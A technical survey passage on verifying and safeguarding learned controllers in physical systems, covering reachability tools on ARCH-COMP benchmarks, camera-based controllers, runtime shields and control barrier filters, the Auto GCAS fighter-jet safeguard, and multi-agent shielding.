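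| Airplane | 2 s | unsafe, in 6.8 s | unsafe, in 6.1 s | unsafe, in 1.9 s |

The quadrotor is a simulated drone with 12 state variables that must climb to about one metre and settle there. CORA, which uses curved, many-sided sets, proved that it does a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which split the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach proved it only after shrinking each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

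In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Simulated runs appear to obey the limit, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the states. The fastest allowed start is also within 0.01 metres per second of the limit, so even a slightly oversized set violates the specification. JuliaReach proved the property with the starting velocities halved.

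All three tools in the table quickly found a run in which the simulated airplane leaves its safe region. JuliaReach found one within 0.7 seconds. CORA looks for unsafe runs by random simulation and then confirms them with set-based analysis.

Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools working on the same 12 benchmarks, and the four tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same cases as before. JuliaReach got faster, cutting one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Outside the competition, Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 set, converted to discrete time steps. It produced usable reachable sets for ten, more than any competing tool, but failed on the quadrotor and the docking task.

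### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers of the same size for a simulated robot that must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error from individual states. The other learned from small sets of states, and training adjusted its weights according to the whole set of possible outputs. This discourages the network from reacting very differently to nearly identical states.

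A network with steadier outputs is easier to bound, and the bounds stay tight for longer. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the first controller but 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

This comparison covers only one pair of controllers, so it can't show how large the benefit usually is. The competition also checks only that both controllers meet the specification, not how quickly or smoothly they drive. Training image classifiers to be verifiable made them much less accurate, and controllers trained this way may also perform worse. Still, a saving this large suggests that engineers who want a proof should plan for it before they train the controller.

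### Proofs about collision warnings

VerticalCAS is a research model of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Once a second, one of nine small networks, selected according to the previous advisory, issues the pilot a new one, such as "do not descend". The benchmark starts with the pilot's aircraft descending toward another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, 25 seconds before the two overlap horizontally. They must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

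The outcome depends on the rate of descent and on how hard the pilot pulls up. The tools cannot easily handle every possible pilot response, so they use either a middle acceleration or the worst one allowed. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases.

| Initial descent | Middling response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 feet per second | proved safe | unsafe |
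| 25.5 feet per second | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 feet per second | unsafe | unsafe |

The case at 22.5 feet per second is borderline. If the pilot pulls up from the first second at 7/24 of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft come within about 103 feet of each other vertically, compared with 98 feet at a quarter of gravity. The network can give the same advice in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model of the pilot. The check ends 15 seconds before the aircraft overlap horizontally, so a violation isn't yet a near-collision, and a case marked as safe doesn't cover the moment when they pass.

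A different kind of proof can cover every speed and any length of time. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a car at distance d from a stop sign. The car brakes at b, accelerates at no more than A and makes a decision at least every ε seconds. A computer-checked proof shows that it never passes the sign if it accelerates only when

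2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

With b = 6, A = 2, ε = 0.1 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car may accelerate only if it is at least 36 metres away. The proof treats these quantities as symbols, so it holds for all their values and for any number of decisions, but a person usually has to work out the condition and guide the proof.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues applied this method to ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. ACAS X picks its advisories from a large table of scores, not with a network. The researchers modeled both aircraft and the pilot's response as a hybrid system, and derived formulas for the positions from which an advisory keeps the aircraft apart. They checked the proof with the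 proof assistant KeYmaera. They then compared these safe regions with the advisories from the version under development, and found states where its advice was unsafe according to the theorem, even if the pilot followed it as the model assumes.

Some of those conflicts might not end in a collision, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later. A later version of the analysis accounted for these follow-up advisories. The method is also valuable for learned systems, because the safe regions don't depend on how a system chooses its advice, so engineers could compare a network's advisories with them in the same way.

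### When the controller uses a camera

All the controllers above receive exact numbers for position and speed, but a camera-based controller receives pixels, and nobody can write down the set of all images that look like a runway. Researchers have tried several substitutes for that set.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the aircraft's camera with an image generator, as in the taxiway benchmark of the neural network competition. They trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Using ordinary reachability tools, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre for every image the generator can produce.

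To make this feasible, Katz and colleagues simplified the problem. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16 and replaced the first generator with a smaller network that imitates it. They acknowledge that the generator will almost never reproduce a real image exactly, so they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. A small distance is reassuring, but it remains unproved that the generator covers what a real camera would see.

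Besides position and heading, the generator takes two numbers with no clear physical meaning, which makes it hard to tell which conditions the proof covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained an image model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. They also built a stronger verifier and tested it on a car that must brake for an obstacle. With an older image generator, it settled every starting region, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left open. With their own model and colour images, it settled over 80%. (A settled region is one the verifier either proved safe or found a bad run in, so the share proved safe may be lower.)

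Other image models are less realistic but make proofs easier. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model that produces exactly one image for each state, which leaves out changes in light or weather. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how each object's pixels move and change as the machine moves, instead of using learned images. This method suits the simple simulated tasks it was tested on, such as balancing a pole on a cart, better than it would suit a city street.

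A different approach leaves the camera and the network out of the proof. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied a taxiing aircraft that uses a 24-layer network to estimate its position and heading. They modelled only the steering and the motion, and used an algorithm to find which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The result is the weakest assumption about perception that still guarantees safety, so it allows harmless mistakes. For example, if the aircraft starts out straight and centred, any estimate that leads the controller to go straight is acceptable, even if it is wrong.

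These assumptions were compact, with 7 to 301 states depending on how finely the model divided the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network and the camera satisfy them. They suggest checking the network's estimates against the assumption while the aircraft taxis, and aborting if the estimates violate it. In a model based on 11,108 images, the system with this check was always safe, but the chance of an abort approached 100% as the run got longer. A more accurate network only delayed this. One cause was poor perception. In the data for one version of the network, 68% of the estimates for an aircraft well to one side of the line put it in the middle.

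A *perception contract* states how wrong perception may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a rule that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state. The real perception system must produce an estimate in that set, at least under stated conditions, and the machine must stay safe whichever permitted estimate it receives. In the simple taxiing example, the contract could require the estimated offset to be within 1 metre of the true offset. Under this contract, an aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the line stays within 1 metre of it if the controller corrects half of the estimated offset each second.

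Meeting the second requirement takes an ordinary proof about a few numbers. The first is again a claim about a camera in the real world, and engineers usually have to support it with data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore replaces the fixed error bound with a probabilistic model, which engineers then test in the place where the machine will operate. The result is a probability of safety, with a stated level of confidence that the model fits that environment.

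### When the machine differs from the model

The strongest objection to all these proofs is that a real machine may not follow the equations they rely on. Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind most such proofs, any of which can fail on a real road: the system knows where the relevant objects are, at least within some error; the designer knows what every vehicle or person nearby might do; and the equations predict well enough how each action affects quantities such as position and speed.

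Small modelling choices can change the verdict. In the ARCH-COMP pendulum benchmark, the controller acts 20 times a second, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse a controller that reacts continuously, and it found that the pendulum then breaks the specification. Both verdicts are correct for the systems analysed, but only the first three tools analysed the controller as its designers meant it to run.

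Supporters of formal proof reply, as Seshia and colleagues did, that the machine can monitor the model's assumptions while it operates. In the braking car, a tenth of a second of full braking must reduce the speed by at least 0.6 metres per second, and a smaller drop proves the model wrong. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method derives such checks from the model and proves them correct. These checks are an advantage over a safety case based only on test miles, which often leaves its assumptions about future conditions unstated.

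Fulton and colleagues go further, proposing that a machine should learn from a failed check, build a corrected model, and derive new control rules with a new proof. Their early experiments with this idea used an Atari video game, a setting very different from driving a car.

A check also has to fail early enough to be useful. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car travelling at 20 metres per second would start braking about 35 metres from the obstacle and detect the error within a tenth of a second, but would still hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. To avoid the crash, it would have to measure how slippery the road is, perhaps by testing its brakes lightly, while still more than 67 metres away.

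## Simulations and field records of safeguards that check each action

Engineers can also try to make a machine safe without proving anything about its learned policy. They put a small component between the policy and the machine to check each action before the machine carries it out. If they can prove that the component never lets an unsafe action through, the policy can be as large and as hard to understand as they like.

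Safeguards that check each action suit systems that keep learning, because a proof about the checking component covers every policy, including an untrained one that acts at random. A proof about a network's weights no longer applies after the next training update. Researchers have tested these safeguards on learning systems mostly in small simulated environments. The longest field record comes from fighter jets, where the safeguard protects a human pilot.

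### One decision by the braking car

Suppose the imaginary car has weaker brakes than before, which slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Ten times a second, its policy chooses between braking and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the policy chooses to accelerate. The safeguard calculates whether the car could still stop afterwards:

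- In a tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres at its present speed, plus ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01 metres because it is accelerating.
- Its speed is then 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.8 metres to stop.

The total is about 42.8 metres, so the safeguard allows the car to accelerate only if the obstacle is farther away than that. If the obstacle is 42.5 metres away, the safeguard brakes instead, and the car stops in 40 metres with 2.5 metres to spare. (The stop-sign condition that Fulton and colleagues proved gives the same 42.8 metres.)

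The car is recoverable if full braking would stop it before it reaches the obstacle. The safeguard keeps a recoverable car recoverable however the policy chooses its actions, by the same reasoning as for the margin in the first braking example. It can't prevent a crash if the car starts 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, because no action would stop the car in time.

### The Simplex architecture

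Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could run new control software on a machine without having to trust it. It has three parts besides the untrusted controller:

- A monitor measures the state of the machine.
- A trusted backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe from every state in some known region.
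- A switching rule gives control to the backup before the untrusted controller can take the machine out of that region.

In the braking car, the backup is full braking, its region is the set of recoverable states, and the switching rule is the 42.8-metre calculation. The backup doesn't need to be good at the machine's job, so a controller that only brakes can be a good backup even though it will never deliver a passenger.

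Engineers also have to decide when to return control. After half a second of braking from 42.5 metres, the car is down to 17.5 metres per second, and the rule would let it accelerate again for a tenth of a second. Switching back that soon is safe but makes the ride jerky, so designers often require extra margin first.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a Simplex layer for machines that use large AI models, because nobody can verify the models. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the idea.

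### Shields computed by solving a game

A person can easily work out by hand when a car must brake, but for a specification with several interacting rules, a computer can work out which actions to block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted an earlier technique for computing these actions to learning systems, and called the safeguard a shield. Most later work on the subject builds on this paper.

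The computer treats the problem as a game between the learner and its surroundings. In each round, the surroundings do anything the world model allows, and the learner picks an action. The computer then finds the states from which the learner can't be sure of staying safe:

1. Mark every state that breaks the specification as lost.
2. Mark any other state as lost if the surroundings can force the game from there into a lost state, whatever the learner does.
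3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new states.

The shield allows an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to a state that isn't lost. So it blocks an action only when that action could end badly in the model.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out every second whether it is open or not. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner tries to save energy without knowing in advance how heating costs depend on the water level. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate would fill the tank from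 94 litres if nobody was using water.

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished training and was not designed for a shield. But if the learner receives the reward for the replacement action, training does not discourage it from choosing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may contain unsafe actions even if the learner is penalized for each of them, so a shield used this way has to stay on after training.

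### Limits on the probability of harm

In many settings every action carries some risk, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would block them all. Researchers then use a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state after each action. From this model a computer can calculate V(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. V is 1 in a bad state. In any other state, each action has a probability-weighted average of V over its possible next states, and V is the smallest of these averages.

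A safeguard that blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a set amount can still let small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent that picks the riskier option at each step raises its probability of ending in the bad state from 10% to 27.1%.

Heck and colleagues also proved that when the specification tolerates some risk, no shield can guarantee safety in every model without sometimes interfering with a safe policy. Their proof amounts to the following puzzle. A coin toss sends a robot into one of two corridors. Each corridor has a safe door and a door that leads to a pit, and the specification allows a 50% chance of falling in. A policy that takes the pit door only in the left corridor is safe by this standard, and so is one that takes it only in the right corridor. A policy that takes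 it in both always falls in. When the robot reaches for the pit door on the left, the shield can't observe what it would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a safe policy. If it allows the action, it must block the pit door on the right, which interferes with the other safe policy. (A shield that tolerates no risk doesn't have this problem.)

They solve this by deciding in advance which risks to allow. Their online shield first allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the actions it blocked and permits an action from then on if, with that action added, even the worst policy the shield allows stays within the limit.

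The table shows some of their results for simulated agents trained to maximise reward without regard for safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The classical shield tolerates no added risk, and the local shield limits the added risk of each action separately.

| Task | Risk limit | No shield | Classical shield | Local shield | Online shield |
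|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, 100% allowed | 1.0%, 79% allowed |
| Drone delivery | 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% allowed | 0.1%, 21% allowed | 4.9%, 25% allowed |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24.0%, 100% allowed | 16.0%, 54% allowed |
| Larger drone delivery | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed | 19.7%, 73% allowed |

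The local shield tended to block almost every risky action or none. It worked better than the online shield on the larger drone task, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The online shield was fast enough for many machines. It handled at least 700 decisions a second on one processor core and used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory, though the largest of these worlds had only about 87,000 states.

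### Control barrier filters

A shield that picks from a short list of actions can be abrupt. At 42.5 metres, the braking car must brake fully because its only other option is to accelerate at the full 2 metres per second squared. If the car can choose any acceleration between those two, a *control barrier filter* finds the safe one closest to the policy's output. Aaron Ames and colleagues set out the modern form of the method in 2014, with adaptive cruise control as an example.

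The filter needs a function that is zero or positive in every state it must keep the machine in. For the car, this can be the margin from the first braking example, which with these brakes is m = d − v²/10. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains of it:

rate of change of m ≥ −γm.

The number γ is a setting that the engineer chooses. If the margin shrinks by at most a fixed fraction of itself per second, it can get closer and closer to zero but never pass it. When the car accelerates at a, the margin changes at a rate of −v − va/5, so the condition becomes

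a ≤ 5 × (γm/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second and 42.5 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 2.5 metres. With γ = 10 per second, the filter reduces the requested acceleration from 2 to 1.25 metres per second squared. With γ = 1, it starts braking at 60 metres, so the stop begins earlier and more gently. If the car were still travelling at 20 metres per second at 42.5 metres, this setting would require a deceleration of about 4.4. As the margin approaches zero, the acceleration limit approaches −5, which is full braking, so the car always has an acceleration that satisfies the condition. For a machine with several motors, the filter adjusts several numbers at once and finds the smallest change by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

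The condition assumes that the filter acts continuously. A car that accelerates at 1.25 for a full tenth of a second ends up 8 millimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. Engineers therefore need a little extra margin, or a version of the condition for discrete time steps. They also have to find a suitable function, which is about as hard as finding a barrier certificate for an offline proof.

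### Learning the odds while acting

So far, the policy could change while the world model stayed fixed. A system that learns during operation may also have to learn the probabilities its shield depends on.

Estimating these probabilities directly from data is risky. If a robot has crossed a wet tile 100 times without slipping, the simplest estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, although by the rule of three it could be as high as 3%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead compute a range for each probability, with 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct at once. Their shield assumes the worst values in these ranges. They proved that any policy it allows meets the safety limit if the ranges are correct.

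They compared this robust shield with one built on simple estimates, using two versions of each of three simulated tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. With few or moderate amounts of data, the shield built on simple estimates often broke the safety limit, even when the learner earned high rewards. The robust shield stayed within the limit. As the data grew to 20,000 samples per action in each state, its rewards approached those of a shield built on the true probabilities. In one slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges too wide to build a robust shield. The method also needs a simulator that can try every action in every state, including, for a car, actions that cause crashes.

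Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data while the learner works. Their system is given the possible transitions between states but not their probabilities, and it rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. They ran it 100 times in each of five small simulated worlds. In the hardest, a craft earns points for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in.

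| Safeguard in the gravity world | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with learned probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

Enforcing safety accounts for about half of the lost reward, since even a shield given the true probabilities loses 10.5 points. The other 11.6 points are lost because those probabilities are unknown.

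These figures describe the finished policy, and safety is harder to ensure during learning. If a cautious shield blocks every unfamiliar action, the system cannot learn that some of them are harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random, which is fine in a simulation but which few operators would accept in a car.

Their shield also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. In one environment, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with danger later on. With a shield that looked 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly, the same as without a shield. With a shield that looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes ended badly. The shield's 5% risk limit also applies to each state separately, so the total risk can exceed 5%. In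 a simulated aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes.

Updating a shield at the wrong moment can break its guarantee even if the model is perfect. Suppose the shield in the two-corridor puzzle updates as soon as the robot reaches for a door. If the coin sends the robot left, the shield calculates that allowing the left pit door keeps the total risk at 50%, so it allows that door. If the coin sends the robot right, it allows the right pit door for the same reason. The robot therefore always falls in. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating their shield only between episodes. A robot that runs for months without a natural break would need another way to divide its operation into episodes.

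### Learning the backup

Engineers write the backup by hand in the Simplex architecture, but *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains it. One policy learns to earn rewards, and the backup policy learns only to stay safe. Before each action, the system estimates how likely the machine is to reach a bad state if it takes the proposed action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this risk exceeds the limit for the current step, the backup acts instead.

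The risks allowed at each step must add up to no more than the total limit ε, even if the machine never stops. One way is to allow a risk of 6ε/(π²n²) at step n, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The safety proof doesn't depend on how the reward-seeking policy behaves, so that policy can keep learning. The proof does require that the machine start in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and that the system estimate the risks correctly.

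The guarantee holds from the first episode if the system has the true probabilities, but if it has to estimate them, the guarantee depends on having tried every action in every state enough times. Another version learns the risks directly, without a model, and its guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with an earlier shield, ProbShield, on four small tasks with known probabilities. RECREG earned more reward on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a bomb-filled grid world. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety probability on one task, by amounts that chance could explain. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version for image-based tasks on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. This version kept violations low and scored higher than the rival methods, but it had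 no comparable guarantee because it relied on a learned model of the game.

### Repairing a broken assumption

New data can also show that a rule in the world model is false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original shield relied on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, no action satisfied both requirements.

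When their system detects such a violation, it pauses the learner, weakens the false assumption and checks whether any controller could still meet the specification. If none can, it weakens the requirements as well and computes a new shield. In the mine, it changed the first rule to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane". An engineer can read the change, which is a useful by-product.

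In the simulated mine, a learner with the fixed shield broke its rules in every test episode, while one with the self-repairing shield never broke them. The results were similar in Seaquest when the researchers made the oxygen run out faster than the shield assumed. The learner with the self-repairing shield again never broke the rules, though its average score fell from 225 in training to 59.

Success here means following the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. A mining engineer would probably also have given methane priority over flooding, but the program found that change by logic, without information about the damage a flood would cause. On a real machine, a person should probably decide in advance which requirements the system may weaken.

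### Ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

The US Air Force has used a safeguard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It continuously compares the path of a possible recovery manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to recover, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The design closely resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the untrusted controller is a human pilot rather than a learned policy.

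Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to DefenceTalk, the Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. One of the pilots was a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces. The system recovered the aircraft, and the trainee later met the squadron that had tested it (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The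 F-35 received the technology in 2019, and F-16 crews were still maintaining it in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

Calculating a failure rate from these counts of rescues would also require the number of flights, the false alarms and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Investigators also have to judge whether each pilot would have crashed without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious but harder otherwise. Still, a dozen rescues are strong evidence that a monitor, a late switch and a simple recovery manoeuvre can work together on a fast aircraft outside the laboratory.

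The record is less informative about learned policies. The ground stays where the map shows it, whereas a safeguard in a car has to detect moving people. Pilots also have every reason to stay well clear of the ground, but a learner that gets its reward whether or not the shield intervenes may move towards the boundary and trigger the shield constantly. In the mine simulation, one fixed shield overrode the learner in 40% of time steps. Such a learner could encounter a fault every hour that a pilot would encounter once in a career.

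### Wrong models and missed obstacles

A shield is only as reliable as its world model and sensors. The car's safeguard, like the controllers in the earlier examples, would brake too late on a wet road.

One way to handle a wrong model is to use a pessimistic one, for example by assuming that a car's brakes are always wet. This works if the designer has thought of rain, but it makes the car slower on dry days. The other three methods are assuming the worst within a range, learning the probabilities while acting, and repairing false rules. Researchers have tested these only in simulations, where each helped when the model was wrong in the way the method was built to handle. The robust and adaptive shields described above need a finite list of relevant states, and a repair can begin only after the machine has observed a violation, which may be too late.

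Most of these experiments leave out the sensor problem, because the shield reads the true state of the simulated world even when the learner sees only images. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path and its planner takes it, so the robot may notice the obstacle too late to stop. A shield that reads the same faulty state would also approve the action.

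Engineers can allow for a known sensor error. If the distance reading may be wrong by up to a metre, the braking car's threshold rises from 42.8 to 43.8 metres. A larger threshold doesn't help if the sensor misses an obstacle completely. A separate sensor for the shield would help, provided it doesn't fail in the same conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that perception software should report "unknown" when its operating conditions don't hold, so that the safeguard can react. This is sensible, but the software must be able to detect when those conditions don't hold.

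### Blocked actions

Shields can block useful actions. In Heck and colleagues' simulation of a slippery corridor, the classical shield allowed only 2% of a reward-seeking agent's actions, while their online shield, with a 10% risk limit, allowed 20%. Accepting some risk and tracking it therefore reduces the blocking but doesn't eliminate it.

Auto GCAS avoids most of this problem by intervening very late. Air Combat Command's design requirements for the system include activating only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Earlier takeovers would frustrate pilots who fly low on purpose. Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system. Late intervention requires accurate knowledge of the terrain and of how the aircraft will respond. A safeguard in a car that has less information about its surroundings must intervene earlier, so better sensors and models also give the policy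 more freedom.

Comparing a shielded learner with an unshielded one can overstate the reward lost to the shield. The unshielded learner often scores well because it takes the risks the shield exists to prevent, as the craft in the gravity world did when it crashed in almost every episode. The fair comparison is with the best policy that meets the same safety limit.

### When no safe fallback exists

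Every design in this section needs some action that keeps the machine safe. A car on an empty street can stop. Aircraft can't stop, but a jet with enough height can pull up. A car in a fast freeway lane has no equally good option, because stopping there is dangerous and the safety of pulling over depends on what the other drivers do.

Solving the safety game at least shows in advance whether a fallback exists in the model. If the starting state is lost, no shield can guarantee the specification, and the engineers have to change the machine, its operating conditions or the requirement. For example, they could keep the car off freeways or lower its speed where visibility is limited.

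If a machine reaches a state with no safe action, the shield can still choose the least dangerous one. Brorholt and colleagues' shield does this whenever no action meets its limit, which was most of the time in the aircraft task. Goodall and Belardinelli's learned backup may find escape manoeuvres that no engineer thought of. But the trusted part of the system is then also learned, and its safety depends on how well the system can calculate the risk of following it.

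## Proofs and simulations for many systems acting together

Two delivery robots can collide even if each maker has proved that its robot avoids any obstacle that moves in a straight line. Suppose the robots are each 0.8 metres wide and meet head-on in a corridor. Each always moves a metre to one side in time. The northbound robot moves to its left and the southbound robot to its right, so both move west, stay in line with each other and collide. Both proofs are still correct, but they don't cover this case because each robot changed course.

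If both robots had dodged to their own right, as aircraft do when they meet head-on, their centres would have passed 2 metres apart. Two robots running the same program with this rule would pass safely, so identical software helps here, although it can also make a whole fleet fail together.

### Counting the cases

A group of n systems has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten robots and about 8 million for 4,000 cars. If each of the ten robots has 20 possible states, each pair has 400 joint states, and a laptop can check all 45 pairs almost instantly.

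Checking systems in pairs can miss failures that need three. Suppose a charging station can supply two robots at once, but a third blows the fuse. Every pair of robots would pass the test even though the whole group can fail. To rule out such failures by brute force, engineers have to check every joint state of all ten robots. With 20 states each, the robots have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹³. Checking a million states per second would take about four months, and an eleventh robot would raise that to six and a half years.

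### One shield for the group, or one for each area

The shields in the previous section protect a single learner. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) presents two kinds for groups. The centralised shield receives all the agents' chosen actions. If the combination is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Building this shield requires solving a safety game over the agents' joint states, and on the paper's grid maps this failed with more than two agents.

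Their factored shields divide the map into blocks, for example of three by three cells, with one shield per block. Each shield monitors the agents currently in its block. An agent can cross a boundary only if the shields on both sides allow it; otherwise it stays where it is. Every shield in the experiments took less than two minutes to compute.

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. In the largest tests, four simulated agents learned to reach their targets over 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, they collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another, with the same learning method and number of agents. How often agents collide evidently depends heavily on their starting points and targets.

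ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, a larger penalty for collisions. With a simple learning method, the larger penalty didn't reliably stop the collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets.

Factored shields can delay agents at boundaries. On one map, where the best route takes 18 steps, agents needed about 28 steps with a centralised shield and 30 with factored shields. Their average reward was 73.9 with the centralised shield and 38.0 with the factored ones. Without a shield they needed 43 steps, so on this map shielding helped them learn. The factored design also needs constant communication between agents and shields, and it assumes that "stay" is a safe action, which is not true for an aircraft.

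### Promises between neighbours

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits one large proof into several small ones. Suppose engineers prove that system A satisfies property G whenever system B satisfies property P, and separately prove that B always satisfies P. Then the two systems together satisfy G. The engineers who study A need to know only P, not how B works.

The rule fails if the promises form a circle. Suppose two robots share a doorway that holds only one. Robot A promises to stay out whenever B stays out, and B promises to stay out whenever A does. These promises don't guarantee that both stay out. If both enter at once, neither breaks its promise, because each promise applies only when the other robot stays out. Engineers can sometimes repair such an argument by adding time to the promises. If both robots start outside, and each stays out for the next second provided the other has stayed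 out until now, neither can be the first to enter, so both stay out.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses such promises to give each agent its own shield, with no communication while the agents run. It shows why this is difficult with an abstract example similar to the doorway. A shield that observes only its own robot might let it enter because entering is safe when the other robot is elsewhere, but then both robots may enter. A stricter shield allows only what is safe wherever the other robot is, so neither robot ever gets through.

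The main example is a line of ten cars. A random process drives the front car, and each of the other nine chooses once a second whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Each of the nine must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car ahead, and it observes only that gap and the two cars' speeds. At first, no shield could guarantee this for a car in the middle, because the car behind might ram it and leave it unable to move. It then couldn't avoid the car ahead, which can reverse in this model.

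The solution was to let each car's proof assume that the car behind won't hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees exactly that. The rearmost car relies on nobody, the next relies on the rearmost, and so on up the line, so the promises never form a circle. (In the model, nothing drives behind the rearmost car. On a public road, a truck might.)

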